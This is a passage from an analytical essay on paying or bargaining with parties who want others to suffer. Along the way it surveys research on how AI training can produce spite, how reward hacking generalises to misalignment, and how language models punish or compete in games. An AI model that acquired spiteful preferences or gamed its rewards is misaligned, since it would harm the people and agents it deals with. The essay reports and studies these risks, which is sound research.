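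History suggests that some refusals to compromise are less absolute than they sound. Imperial Japan's government treated surrender as unthinkable and fought on after losing its navy and air force and after the destruction of Hiroshima. It surrendered after the second atomic bomb. That was a response to overwhelming force rather than a bargain, and few people who want to relieve extreme suffering would want to use such force to do it. Hitler and Stalin also cooperated for almost two years, although their ideologies were bitterly opposed.

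Their pact is weak evidence that fanatics would bargain over relieving their enemies' suffering. A non-aggression treaty does not ask either side to be kinder to the people it hates, so both could sign it without compromising on anything they held sacred. It also ended with a German invasion. Althaus and colleagues argue that fanatics' threats are more believable than their promises. If someone thinks you deserve to die, his threat to kill you is credible, but his offer to protect you in return for help is much less so. This undermines the third premise of the cheap-compromise argument, that parties can make bargains and keep them, even when there are terms both sides would accept.

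Althaus and colleagues note that many members of fanatical movements are conformists or opportunists. Such people might welcome a good offer, but a few true believers can be enough to wreck a deal. A Jewish extremist assassinated Israel's prime minister Yitzhak Rabin, and Muslim extremists assassinated Egypt's president Anwar Sadat, after each leader had made concessions for peace. A leader who privately wanted to accept an offer to relieve enemies' suffering might therefore not dare to.

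Even so, some fanatics may be willing to trade. Someone with fussy tastes or a hatred of compromise may be hard to bargain with on every subject, but only a party that wants extreme suffering will find relief itself unacceptable. Some of the fanatics Althaus and colleagues describe do want such suffering, while others want obedience, territory or paradise for themselves. Relief may matter little to this second group, and they may agree to it as long as nobody presents it as a concession to evil.

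### Would hostile wishes survive reflection?

A defender of the cheap-compromise argument can reply that hostile wishes rest on mistakes. Fanatics blame their enemies for crimes they did not commit, or believe that a god demands their enemies' torment. If people knew more and thought more carefully, they would stop wanting others to suffer, and a compromise to prevent that suffering would no longer go against their wishes.

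Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and were "more the people they wished they were". He suggested that this might work even if a terrorist group built the AI, because anyone wise enough to build it safely would probably have the humility to include the whole world's values rather than just the group's own commandments. Althaus and colleagues answer that the group could steal the technology without having the wisdom needed to develop it, just as past regimes acquired rockets and nuclear weapons without becoming more reasonable.

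They also doubt that the idealised version of a fanatic would be kind. Many fanatics reject the premise that learning more should change one's beliefs, because they think they already have the truth from an infallible source. Such a fanatic may wish to be more devout and unyielding. Some try to change the facts when these conflict with their doctrine. Yigal Amir, who killed Rabin, apparently did so partly to make predictions in the Torah come true.

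Althaus and colleagues imagine a theocratic ruler in 2040 who has had thousands of people tortured and executed and then gains control of a superintelligent AI. To correct his beliefs, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. An AI whose only goal was to serve him might spare him that pain and arrange the world to match his faith. It isn't obvious whether the ruler "really" wants the truth, and the result depends on how the AI's designers define reflection.

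The reply works best when the wish to punish rests on a factual error. Someone who wants to punish a group for a crime should lose that reason after learning that the group is innocent. Religious belief need not be an obstacle either. Althaus and colleagues know of no serious theologian who has called for people to build a hell, and they say that most believers would think it blasphemous because Christianity and Islam reserve such judgment for God. A religious respondent who endorsed the idea in a survey might drop it after talking to a priest or an imam.

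The belief that some people deserve to suffer is a harder case. Althaus and colleagues believe that nobody ultimately deserves to suffer, because nobody has the kind of free will that would make them deserve it, but philosophers dispute this. Someone could know every fact about a torturer's crimes and upbringing and still think the torturer should suffer, and it's unclear what further information would change their mind. The wish doesn't depend on religion either. According to Althaus and colleagues, China and the United Kingdom both have atheist or agnostic majorities, and some respondents in each country met the strict measure.

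The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* with a detailed fantasy of torturing Hitler, but he is adamant that he would never want to act on it, partly because of his understanding of human behaviour. In a case like his, the hostile impulse remains, but on reflection he would not bargain to satisfy it. Other people may feel the same impulse and endorse it.

Althaus and colleagues think that many people with sadistic or psychopathic traits are aware of them and wish they did not have them, whereas fanatics are more likely to stand by their wish to harm. Sadism may therefore be less stubborn than it first appears, even though it contains no false belief to correct. But the two groups can overlap. According to *What is malevolence?*, an essay on such traits, they are compatible with moral convictions, so a sadist may adopt an ideology that makes cruelty look like a duty. Such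 a person would have two reasons to resist changing, his enjoyment of cruelty and his belief that it is right.

Reflection can help only if it happens before a party acts irreversibly, and a party that is certain of its values has little reason to wait. Althaus and colleagues suggest that supporters of reflection might persuade fanatics by telling them that, if they are right, more knowledge can only vindicate them. A party that wants endless punishment would also lose very little by starting a century late, so in principle it could agree to leave its enemies unharmed while it reflected. But a fanatic may regard the willingness to reflect as the first step towards heresy.

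## Estimating how much power such preferences will have

Counting the people who have hostile wishes is a poor way to predict how much suffering those wishes will cause. In one experiment in *A behavioral measure for spite* (2026), more than half of the participants made at least one hypothetical choice to harm someone they disliked even though they would lose something too. But most people never have much power over those they dislike, and one hypothetical choice doesn't show that a person would give up anything real. A single dictator who hates a minority, however, may have the power to imprison its members.

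An estimate therefore has to cover how much power is behind a preference, how strongly its holder feels it, how many resources it takes to satisfy, and whether others can stop the holder from acting alone. In a negotiation over relief, the strength of the preference determines the hostility cost. The other three factors determine how much suffering the holder can inflict if no agreement is reached.

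Suppose a hostile party controls 1 percent of a billion star systems and uses a tenth of its share to torment its enemies. That would fill a million star systems with suffering. If everyone else felt a faint spite but would use none of their share to act on it, they would add nothing to the total.

North Korea shows how little economic power a government needs to mistreat people inside its borders. Althaus and colleagues put the country's annual output at only about $30 billion. It runs political prison camps, and other countries leave it alone partly because it can threaten them with enormous damage. Much of the cruelty in the camps is meant to crush dissent, but a government that wanted suffering for its own sake would have the same protection.

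### A framework for the relative power of sadism

Buhler breaks the problem into parts in *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, which he wrote in 2024 and posted a year later with a warning that his views might have changed. He starts with the total power of all agents who could shape the long-term future, then asks what share belongs to agents likely to cause astronomical harm. Sadism, which he defines broadly as any intrinsic preference for more suffering, is one reason an agent might cause such harm. Its relative power depends on whether sadistic agents exist and whether they can gain decisive influence.

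Sadistic agents are more likely to exist if ideas that encourage sadism spread, if heredity or upbringing makes people sadistic, or if developers train powerful AI systems in ways that produce sadistic preferences. They are more likely to gain influence if they see reasons and ways to seek it, and if safeguards against them are weak. Buhler puts no numbers on these factors. He mentions the strength of sadistic preferences only in passing and doesn't discuss how many resources it takes to satisfy them, so an estimate has to include both.

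He thinks it very unlikely by default that any agent would ever create astronomical suffering out of sadism. This makes it harder to reduce the risk safely, because research and public warnings might spread the ideas they are meant to counter. He calls this the saliency hazard, and does not know whether it outweighs the benefits of such work.

Reducing the sadists' share of power might not reduce suffering either. Sadism may go together with traits that make agents more likely to destroy themselves or lose control of the future. Removing sadism could then leave more agents in power and more potential for conflict between them. For example, if the sadists' share fell from 2 percent to 1 percent while the total power of all agents tripled, sadists would have 50 percent more power than before.

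### Could fanatical powers last?

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* roughly estimates, mainly from surveys about support for ideological violence, that 500 million to 1 billion people today are fanatics, or 6 to 12 percent of humanity. Althaus and colleagues call this figure highly uncertain. They count only three authoritarian states, Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan, as clearly under fanatical rule. These have about 2 percent of the world's people and 0.5 percent of its economic output, while liberal democracies have roughly 75 percent of output. Fanatics in other countries also have money and votes, so 0.5 percent understates fanatics' influence, but their share of influence is still far smaller than their share of the population.

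Althaus and colleagues give several reasons to expect fanatics to lose ground:

- **Poor judgement.** Dogma leads to costly mistakes. Nazi Germany's nuclear programme failed partly because the regime rejected "Jewish physics", and the Islamic State wasted resources defending the unimportant town of Dabiq because of a prophecy.
- **Weak coalitions.** Fanatical movements tend to see one another as enemies and moderates as corrupt, whereas liberal democracies can ally around shared procedures even when they disagree about policy.
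- **Emigration.** People usually leave oppressive societies for open ones. The Jewish scientists who fled the Nazis helped the countries that defeated Germany.

Each of these disadvantages has limits. The Soviet Union allowed clear thinking in fields such as weapons research and remained a superpower for decades. Fanatics can steal technology from more open societies, and they can prevent their people from leaving, as North Korea does. These disadvantages also take time to build up, so they would matter much less if fanatics gained control of very powerful AI early. Most fanatical leaders came to power through coups or revolutions, and new movements can grow quickly. The Holocaust began less than 25 years after the Nazi party was founded.

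Althaus and colleagues think fanaticism is more likely to die out than to conquer the world. But they also take seriously a future in which several powers coexist and fanatics permanently control a small part of the universe. They argue that even 1 percent, a figure they use as an illustration, could mean astronomical suffering. They also cite a forecast by the community of Metaculus, a prediction website, of a 74 percent chance that several powers, rather than one, will have transformative AI.

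That forecast covers only one step. Forecasting suffering also requires estimating the chances that at least one of the powers is fanatical, that it lasts, and that it wants extreme suffering. If these were 20, 50 and 25 percent, each conditional on the earlier steps, the overall chance would be just under 2 percent. Those three figures are invented, and any of them could be several times too high or too low.

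Some historical evidence suggests that fanatical regimes can last. Althaus and colleagues observe that domestic protest has never overthrown the most totalitarian of them. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. But a regime can become less fanatical without falling. After Mao, China's Communist Party replaced much of his programme with pragmatic economic management. A dictator's death has often been the best chance for such a change, and AI could remove that chance by enabling radical life extension or by running a copy of the dictator's mind on a computer. AI could also make surveillance good enough to stop any opposition from forming.

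Outsiders might not step in either. If future technology or the distances of space favour defence, a weak regime could hold off much stronger ones. Other powers might also respect its independence, or doubt that the digital minds it was tormenting could feel anything.

### How AI training could produce spite

Hostile preferences could also arise in AI systems whose developers never intended them. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches s-risks, describes four ways training could favour spite. It counts vengefulness and hatred of particular groups as forms of spite.

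Spite can work as a commitment device. An AI that wants to hurt anyone who defies it will go through with a damaging fight that a purely self-interested AI would avoid. Other agents may therefore give way, which would let the spiteful AI score better, but only if they can detect its spite. This could happen in games like Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve.

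**Spite as a proxy for reward.** Suppose an agent can either add 2 points to its own score or take 5 from its only rival. The agent will learn to add the 2 points if training rewards its own score, but if training rewards whoever finishes ahead, the agent does better by hurting its rival and may come to value hurting rivals for its own sake. In a contest among a hundred agents, hurting one rival moves an agent up by at most one place, so the pressure towards spite should be weaker unless an agent can hurt many rivals at once.

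Developers often train AI systems on examples of human behaviour, and people sometimes retaliate even when they gain nothing by it. Negotiators also tend to overestimate how much their interests conflict. A system that copied these tendencies could learn to treat other agents as enemies.

An AI may learn a rule that is harmless in training and generalise it badly. The Center's example is a strategy called grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until its partner cheats and then punishes the partner forever. If every agent cooperates during training, nobody ever carries out the punishment, so training never corrects its harshness. Once training is over, the AI might punish the first cheat it meets without limit.

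The Center's report suggests precautions that take little effort, such as selecting AI systems by their own scores rather than their rank against others, and removing spiteful examples from the training data. But the Center is not confident that these would work on an AI whose goals its developers no longer controlled. Developers may also want an AI to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, so they would need tests that distinguish deterrence from a wish to harm. An AI known to be less spiteful might get worse deals from others, though the Center expects this effect to be small.

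In its *Model Persona Research Agenda*, the Center says that if an AI turns out to have the wrong goals, indifference to people would be better than malice. An indifferent AI would also be easier to bargain with, since supporters of relief would have to compensate it only for the resources that relief uses.

### Tests of spite and punishment in language models

Researchers have begun to test language models for envy, aggression and punitiveness, mostly in small games played for points. In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) gave eight models a choice between four ways of awarding points to themselves and to another model. They then told each model whether it was ahead or behind, revealed an assumed choice by the other model, and let it revise its answer. One set of options shows how much a model would have to mind its rival's score to give up points of its own:

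| Points for itself | Points for the rival | Best choice if it counts each of the rival's points as a loss of |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | less than 0.17 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.17 to 0.67 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.67 to 0.75 |
| −1 | −6 | more than 0.75 |

The weights in the last column come from applying the earlier test for parties who mind each other's gains to the payoffs. Ramamoorthy and colleagues found that some models gave up points to reduce the other player's advantage, while others maximised their own score. When asked directly, the models mostly denied being envious. But the prompts described a competition, so a model that gave up points may simply have been trying to win.

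*The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) provides further evidence that competition can bring out aggression. Models in competitive debates were sometimes aggressive or gave opponents bad reviews to protect themselves. A fair judge made competitive behaviour less frequent. Increasing the group from four to ten models made no significant difference, which is some evidence against the idea that rivalry fades in larger groups. But the experiment concerns how models respond to a competitive situation, not what they learn from being ranked in training.

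*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that standard reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, made models opportunistic when they trained alongside other agents. The resulting models could exploit even advanced commercial models. This is selfishness rather than spite, because exploiting another agent brought them more reward. The Center on Long-Term Risk has tested more directly whether training on constant-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, makes models spiteful in general, but it had not published the results when it described the work in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*.

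Experiments on punishment have produced conflicting results. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,159 adults with 4,068 simulated participants, created by giving four models different personas. One player divided 30 points with another. An observer with 10 points could pay a fee of up to 9 points to wipe out the divider's earnings. All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishment were about 12 times as high for OpenAI's o3-mini as for people, and about 45 times for DeepSeek-R1.

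People punished more as the division became more unfair and less as the fee for punishing rose. The models began punishing heavily as soon as the split went from 15–15 to 16–14, and the fee affected them less. A party that behaved like this with real resources would be hard to buy off. But the points are worth nothing to a language model outside the game, so the experiment cannot measure a hostility cost. All four models are also old now.

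In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by contrast, models used rewards more often than punishments. They played a public goods game, in which players contribute to a pool that benefits the whole group, and could join an institution that let members reward or punish one another. The models used between 0 and 0.88 punishments per reward, compared with 1.66 for people in an earlier experiment.

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran a similar game with groups of four copies of the same model. Agents could give up 1 point to take 3 from another agent. For the median model, at least one agent punished another in 97 percent of runs. The option to punish raises contributions among people, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models for which he could make the comparison. Two models never punished. In a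 different game, one of those two cooperated 58 percentage points less often when he listed the two possible actions in the opposite order. If the order of the options can matter this much, these games are weak evidence of any stable wish to harm.

Some evidence also bears on imitation and faulty generalisation. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), Google's Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models simulated people's answers to questions about motives, and the simulated answers gave malice less weight than real people's answers did. Language models may therefore copy less malice than their training data contain, although a model's answers about motives may not predict its actions.

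Faulty generalisation has clearer support. In *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models on harmless examples of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Some of the models then misbehaved in unrelated ways. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) used narrow additional training to produce antisocial behaviour like that of people with narcissistic, Machiavellian or psychopathic traits. The Center on Long-Term Risk favours one explanation, that models learn bundles of traits that occur together in human writing, so training that strengthens one trait can bring out the rest. Sadism could be part of such a bundle, but neither experiment shows that a model would sacrifice anything to make others suffer.

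### One ruler or a hundred territories

Dividing power among many rulers limits how much any hostile one controls, but it may also leave each free to do as it likes in its own territory. Suppose 1 percent of possible rulers are hostile. In one future, a single ruler drawn at random controls everything. In another, a hundred rulers drawn independently each control an equal territory that nobody else can enter. Each territory has room for a trillion victims.

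| | One ruler | A hundred rulers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one hostile ruler | 1% | about 63% |
| Expected number of hostile territories | 1 | 1 |
| Expected victims if hostile rulers fill all their territory | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Expected victims if each hostile ruler wants 1 billion | 10 million | 1 billion |

If one ruler controls all hundred territories, there is a 1 percent chance that all of them are hostile. If each territory has its own ruler, each has a separate 1 percent chance of being hostile. The expected number of hostile territories is one in both cases, but dividing power makes it extremely unlikely that all are hostile and more likely than not that at least one is. If hostile rulers use everything they have to cause suffering, dividing power doesn't change the expected amount. If each wants only a fixed number of victims, dividing power makes the expected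 amount a hundred times larger, because even one territory has room for that many victims.

The draws might not be independent. If all hundred rulers were AI systems from the same flawed training process, they might all be hostile or all harmless. The expected number of hostile territories would still be one, but the chance of total disaster would return to 1 percent. Rulers might not be a random sample either. If hostile people tried harder to seize total power, and this raised the chance that a single ruler would be hostile to 5 percent, the expected number of hostile territories under a single ruler would be five times as high.

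The comparison also leaves out what the other rulers might do. A single hostile ruler has nobody to bargain with, but one with a single territory has neighbours who might bargain to reduce the torment or use force to stop it. If hostile rulers would otherwise use all their territory, anything the neighbours prevent makes the divided world better on average. But if each hostile ruler wants a billion victims, the neighbours would have to prevent 99 percent of the suffering just to match the 10 million victims expected with a single ruler. They could hardly do that if no territory could be invaded and they had nothing a hostile ruler wanted more than those victims.

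The result would be different if the hundred parties shared one territory and made its laws by majority vote. A hostile party would then have 1 percent of the votes and no land of its own, and the chance of drawing a hostile majority would be practically zero. But somebody would have to enforce the laws, and a hostile party that took control of enforcement could become the single ruler.

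## Paying opponents to accept relief

The main reply to the objection is that people with hostile preferences can usually be paid to accept relief. Someone who enjoys an enemy's suffering also wants other things, such as wealth, territory or safety, and supporters of relief may be able to offer enough of these to make up for the lost enjoyment. In the earlier example, any payment between 60 and 200 was acceptable both to supporters and to opponents whose hostility cost was moderate.

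That range shrinks if either side minds what the other gets. Suppose the opponents count each unit of the supporters' net gain as a loss of one unit. A payment of t leaves the opponents t − 60 ahead and the supporters 200 − t ahead. The opponents will accept only if t − 60 is at least 200 − t, so they need at least 130.

Now suppose the opponents don't mind the supporters' gain, but the supporters hate enriching people who enjoy cruelty. If each unit the opponents receive bothers the supporters as much as losing a unit of their own, then each unit they pay feels like losing two, and they will pay at most 100. A deal is still possible if only one side has such an attitude, but not if both do, because the opponents then need 130 and the supporters will pay at most 100.

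Experiments with the ultimatum game show that people do turn down money when the other side would get more. One player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) models players who may dislike getting less than the other person, and who may also ask what would happen if everyone acted as they do. In the model, only the dislike of getting less, which it treats as spite, leads anyone to reject a positive offer, though moral concern can make a mildly spiteful person hold out for more. The paper's estimates suggest that those who reject low offers include both people who would give a stranger nothing and people who would give a substantial share, so even a generous party may refuse a lopsided deal.

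The payment a hostile party would demand also depends on its wealth. Suppose a party would accept relief for its enemies in exchange for a 50 percent increase in its wealth. It would want 50 units if it owned 100, and 500,000 if it owned a million. Tomasik's Farmer Joe might settle for a couple of shirts, but a ruler who owned a galaxy might want nothing that supporters of relief could offer.

According to the Forethought essay, many people could get most of what they want from a bargain made now, because their most important wants need few resources. Once they are very rich, their remaining wants may grow in step with their resources and become much harder to satisfy. Supporters might therefore get better terms by bargaining before hostile parties become rich.

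### When a party enjoys its rival's losses

Hostility can also raise the price by making conflict less unpleasant. Suppose that if the two sides fail to agree, they will have a fight that costs each of them 40 and leaves the victims suffering. Opponents who don't care how the supporters fare would accept as little as 20 for relief, because they would then lose 40 on the deal, no more than they would lose in the fight. Opponents who enjoy the supporters' losses have less reason to avoid the fight.

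| Weight the opponents put on the supporters' gains and losses | Least they accept if no deal means no change | Least they accept if no deal means a fight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 107 | 93 |
| 1 | 130 | 130 |
| 2 | 153 | 167 |

At a weight of 0.5, the fight costs the opponents 40 but gives them pleasure worth 20, so the prospect of a fight lowers their price by only about 13. At a weight of 1, the pleasure cancels the cost. Above 1, they would rather fight than leave things as they are, and the prospect of a fight raises their price.

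The supporters, who get no such pleasure, would pay up to 240 for a deal that also spared them the fight. If the two sides settled halfway between the opponents' minimum and the supporters' maximum, the supporters would pay 130 to indifferent opponents and 185 to opponents who gave the supporters' losses full weight.

### Malice in a bargaining model

In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, two players divide a pie of size 1, and their impatience determines how much each gets. One proposes a split. The other either accepts or waits a period and makes a counter-offer, and they can continue forever. Each period of delay multiplies the value of a share by δ, a number below 1. If the players make only threats they would carry out, they agree at once, and the proposer gets 1/(1 + δ). When δ is 0.9, this is about 53 percent of the pie.

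In *Malice in the Rubinstein bargaining game*, Guha (2016) models a player who gains κ in every period the other player gets nothing, even if she gets nothing herself. Both players know κ, which is smaller than 1 − δ. If κ were 1 − δ or more, an endless stalemate would be worth at least as much to her as the whole pie.

Suppose the malicious player responds to the first offer. By refusing, she gains κ immediately and can make her own proposal in the next period, so the first proposer has to offer her enough to match both. She receives

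(δ(1 − δ) + κ)/(1 − δ²).

The table applies this to the payment example, with δ at 0.9 and the supporters making the first offer. The pie is the surplus of 140, the difference between the opponents' minimum of 60 and the supporters' maximum of 200. Malice here means the opponents' pleasure at the supporters' going without, which is separate from their hostility towards the victims.

| Malice per period (κ) | Opponents' share of the surplus | Payment |
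|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 126 |
| 0.02 | 58% | 141 |
| 0.05 | 74% | 163 |
| 0.09 | 95% | 193 |

A malicious party therefore gets almost three-quarters of the surplus even if it enjoys each period of stalemate only a twentieth as much as it would enjoy the whole surplus. When both sides are malicious, the effects partly offset each other. If κ is 0.04 for each, the proposer gets about 50.5 percent, which is closer to an equal split than without malice. Guha proves that the two sides still agree immediately as long as their κ values add up to less than 1 − δ.

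Envy gives a party less leverage than malice does. In an earlier model by Stephan Kohler, which Guha discusses, players dislike getting less than half, but they get no pleasure from a stalemate, because nobody is ahead while the pie is undivided. The proposer's share never falls below half.

In the model, malice changes the division without preventing the deal, and the players agree immediately because each knows how malicious the other is. If supporters had to find this out by making low offers that were refused, the victims would suffer in the meantime. Malice may also be more damaging in markets with several traders on each side. *On Trade in Bilateral Oligopolies with Altruistic and Spiteful Agents* (2018) gives examples in which gains from trade are high but no equilibrium with trade exists. A trader may offer nothing if he dislikes the other side's consumption more than he values his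 own extra goods.

### Do enemies bargain after a lawsuit?

Lawsuits between neighbours provide some evidence of how real enemies behave. In a nuisance suit, someone complains that a neighbour's noise, smoke or similar activity interferes with the use of their property. According to a practical version of the Coase theorem, if bargaining is easy, whether the activity continues shouldn't depend much on who wins. A factory that loses can pay the neighbour for permission to continue, and a neighbour who loses can pay the factory to stop.

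The legal scholar Ward Farnsworth, in *The Empirical Accuracy and Judicial Use of the Coase Theorem (Vel Non)*, summarises a study in which he asked the lawyers in twenty such cases what happened after judgment. None of the parties had bargained, and none of the lawyers thought they would have if the other side had won. The lawyers said that the parties hated each other or did not see their rights as something to sell.

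The study is small, and its results do not prove that hostility prevented profitable deals. The courts might have awarded each right to the side that valued it more, which would have left nothing to trade. People who fight to a judgment are also likely to be unusually bitter. The lawyers could only guess what would have happened after the opposite verdict.

The findings suggest that a price can be finite and still be too high. In *The Economics of Enmity*, Farnsworth argues that people who refuse to treat a right as a commodity would usually sell it for some sum, but one larger than the buyer's gain. He calls the extra amount that a bitter winner would need in order to "hold its nose and make the deal" an acrimony premium. Bitterness also reduces what the loser will offer, because paying feels like bribing someone to stop doing wrong. Supporters of relief might feel the same about paying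 a torturer.

Legal scholars disagree about what courts should do when enmity makes bargaining unlikely. Eric Posner proposed that judges award money instead of an injunction in such cases, since the parties will not trade an injunction for cash even when both would gain. Farnsworth thinks judges should usually ignore enmity. If they decided case by case whether two people hated each other too much to bargain, whichever side preferred the remedy given to enemies would have a reason to stir up hatred. He also thinks some enmity is useful, because people behave better if they expect that anyone they wrong will refuse to deal with them.

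#### Paying for a divorce

Some bitter enemies do reach a deal. Under Jewish law, a marriage ends only if the husband willingly gives his wife a document called a get, and some husbands refuse unless she pays. Benjamin Shmueli's *Post-Judgment Bargaining with a Conversation with the Honorable Professor Guido Calabresi* (2015) describes wives who sue such husbands for damages in civil courts and then offer to give up the money in return for the get. It cites Amihai Radzyner's study of eleven of these claims in Israel, in which the husband granted the get in ten cases, although the rabbinical courts had objected that financial pressure could make a divorce invalid. In some of the ten, the husband also paid the damages, so those were not trades.

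Shmueli thinks a trade is likely when a husband mainly wants money, and less likely when he refuses out of ideology or pure revenge. The successful cases therefore show that enemies can bargain, but not that someone who wants the other's misery for its own sake will accept a trade that ends it.

These deals also work differently from a payment for relief. The court's award worsens the husband's disagreement point by making continued refusal expensive. The wife can then buy her freedom with money he owes her, leaving him no richer than if he had never refused. Supporters of relief could copy this only if some authority could penalize the hostile party and collect the penalty.

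### Trades between political opponents

Survey experiments on moral trade suggest that opponents may be more willing to bargain when neither has to pay the other. In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, Krzysztof Pelc put hypothetical deals to about 4,300 Americans in 2024. In the first experiment, 2,244 people imagined giving $100 to a political cause while a stranger gave $100 to the opposite cause. The two could agree to give the money to a charity they liked instead. Ord's two donors on gun policy made a similar deal when they agreed to fund Oxfam. About 86 percent accepted when the causes were Democratic and Republican, and 73 percent when they were for and against abortion rights.

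Pelc then tried to make the deal less attractive by surveying 2,139 Democrats and Republicans in the last days of the presidential campaign and offering public parks as the shared cause. About 83 percent still accepted the deal, including 78 percent of strong partisans and 88 percent of moderates. Describing the other person as strongly committed to the opposing party made almost no difference.

In the first experiment, the most common reason people gave for hesitating was that the other person might not keep the deal. This worry is sensible because, in Pelc's model, a donor who cares more about a party than about parks does best by breaking the agreement while the other side keeps it. Few people said that agreeing would betray their beliefs, but about three times as many said so for abortion (140 of 1,122) as for party politics (44 of 1,122).

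Pelc also tested whether a trade makes opponents dislike each other less. Half the participants in the second experiment answered questions about the other party before considering the deal, and the rest answered after learning that the other person had agreed to it. The second group was slightly more tolerant of the other party and more willing to work with someone from it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Pelc concludes in the draft that the evidence does not show that completing a trade brings opponents closer. However, *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, a conference abstract for the same study, suggests that trade may reduce polarisation by fostering tolerance.

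Most people who accept these deals might still refuse to pay an enemy to stop being cruel. The participants risked no money, and a person can want a party to lose an election without wanting its supporters to suffer. The deal also enriched nobody the participants disliked. Supporters of relief could likewise avoid enriching their opponents by funding something that the opponents value and the supporters do not mind, such as a hospital or a nature reserve. In the payment example, supporters who would pay the opponents at most 100 might spend the full 200 this way.

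### Rewarding real and pretended cruelty

Paying hostile people more to accept relief gives others a reason to pretend to be hostile. In the payment example, an indifferent party would accept relief for 10, and a hostile one would need 60. Supporters can't easily disprove a claim to enjoy someone's pain, and if they pay 60 to everyone who makes one, an indifferent party can make a profit of 50 by lying.

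If supporters refuse to pay more than 10, liars will give in but truly hostile parties will not. Suppose supporters must make one final offer to a party whose feelings they do not know. An offer of 60 always succeeds and leaves them 140 better off. An offer of 10 leaves them 190 better off, but only if the party is indifferent. The lower offer is better for them on average if fewer than about 26 percent of such parties are hostile. The rarer real hostility is, the more reason supporters have to offer only 10, but the victims of truly hostile parties then get no relief.

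A cleverer procedure cannot fully solve this. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) examines bargaining in which only each party knows its own outside option, meaning how well it would do without a deal. Under certain conditions, such as when the parties can transfer gains at a constant rate, a procedure that always produces an efficient outcome must give a party the same expected benefit whatever its outside option is. A hostile party has a better outside option than an indifferent one because it enjoys the suffering that continues without a deal. To be sure of buying relief from hostile parties, supporters therefore have to treat indifferent parties just as generously.

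Payments can also produce real cruelty. Farnsworth observes that a person can gain the advantages of a hot temper by having one or by pretending to. The Center on Long-Term Risk's idea of spite as a commitment device is similar. If others can detect pretence, a group that wants to be paid has a reason to teach its children to hate, or to build AI systems that do, and that hatred would not disappear when the payments stopped.

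Payments could also attract new parties. If supporters pay 0.6 per unit of relief and providing it directly costs 0.1, an indifferent party makes 0.5 for each being it agrees not to torment. A party could therefore profit by creating beings, and the means to torment them, for less than 0.5 each. Supporters could limit this by paying only for victims who existed before the scheme was announced, but they would then have to refuse to pay for victims created later, even when those victims pleaded for relief.

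### Threats

A party that creates victims to be paid is making a threat. The Forethought essay distinguishes threats from trade with an example in which Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice commits to mistreating many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. If he refuses, the animals suffer, and if he pays, he loses resources he could have used for good. Either way, he will probably think the world is worse than it would be without Alice. A trade, by contrast, makes the world no worse by either party's standards.

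Alice does not hate animals, and would leave them alone if she were sure Bob would never pay. A hostile party would hurt its victims even if nobody offered it anything. Supporters therefore have good reason to pay hostile parties and refuse extortionists, but an extortionist like Alice can try to pass as hostile. Paying everyone would encourage more threats, while refusing everyone would abandon victims whom supporters could have saved.

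An extortionist may also carry out a threat after a refusal, perhaps because it has bound itself to do so or wants its future threats to be believed. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that such cases could matter enormously even if they were rare. On some moral views, bad things count for much more than good things. On others, there is a limit to how much good things can add to the value of the future, but not to how much bad things can subtract. Suffering might also take far fewer resources to create than happiness of equal importance.

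Suppose that 99 percent of all resources go to good lives and 1 percent goes to carrying out threats. If each unit used for threats does 200 times as much harm as a unit used for good lives does good, the total value is 99 − 200 = −101, and the future as a whole is worse than nothing.

Threats could do damage even if no one carries them out. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to those who do. MacAskill and Moorhouse are unsure whether all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or whether it would last. They say they have not studied the problem in depth, and that people are reluctant to publish on it because learning about threats can make them more likely.

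### Punishment that only appears to hurt

Supporters might offer a substitute for the suffering. For example, a prison could stage punishments with willing actors or with simulated prisoners that feel nothing. Even a substitute that only partly satisfied the hostile party could lower the price. In the earlier example, an opponent with a hostility cost of 3 per unit demanded 310 for relief that supporters valued at 200. If an imitation gave that opponent half the satisfaction of the real thing, the opponent's hostility cost would fall to 1.5 per unit and the price to 160, not counting the expense of the imitation. A deal would become possible once the imitation provided about 37 percent of the satisfaction.

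Whether a party that knew the truth would get any satisfaction depends on what it wants. Farnsworth distinguishes enemies who only want to avoid each other from those who take pleasure in each other's misery. The first kind needs no imitation, since separation is enough. Some of the second kind may want to see an enemy humbled or publicly declared guilty, and a ceremony could provide that without pain. But someone who believes that a murderer ought to suffer will not accept an actor's pretended suffering as a substitute.

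Some hostile parties may want power over the victim more than the victim's pain. Shmueli suggests, as one explanation for why a husband finally sells his wife a divorce, that forcing her to buy it has already made him feel superior. A party with this motive might accept a symbolic victory. Supporters would still have to decide whether the victims should take part, since a humiliating ceremony could itself be cruel.

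Keeping the imitation secret would be fraud, because the hostile party would not get what it bargained for. If it found out, it could lose all trust in later agreements. Secrecy would also fail against a party that could reliably detect pain by examining the prisoners' minds.

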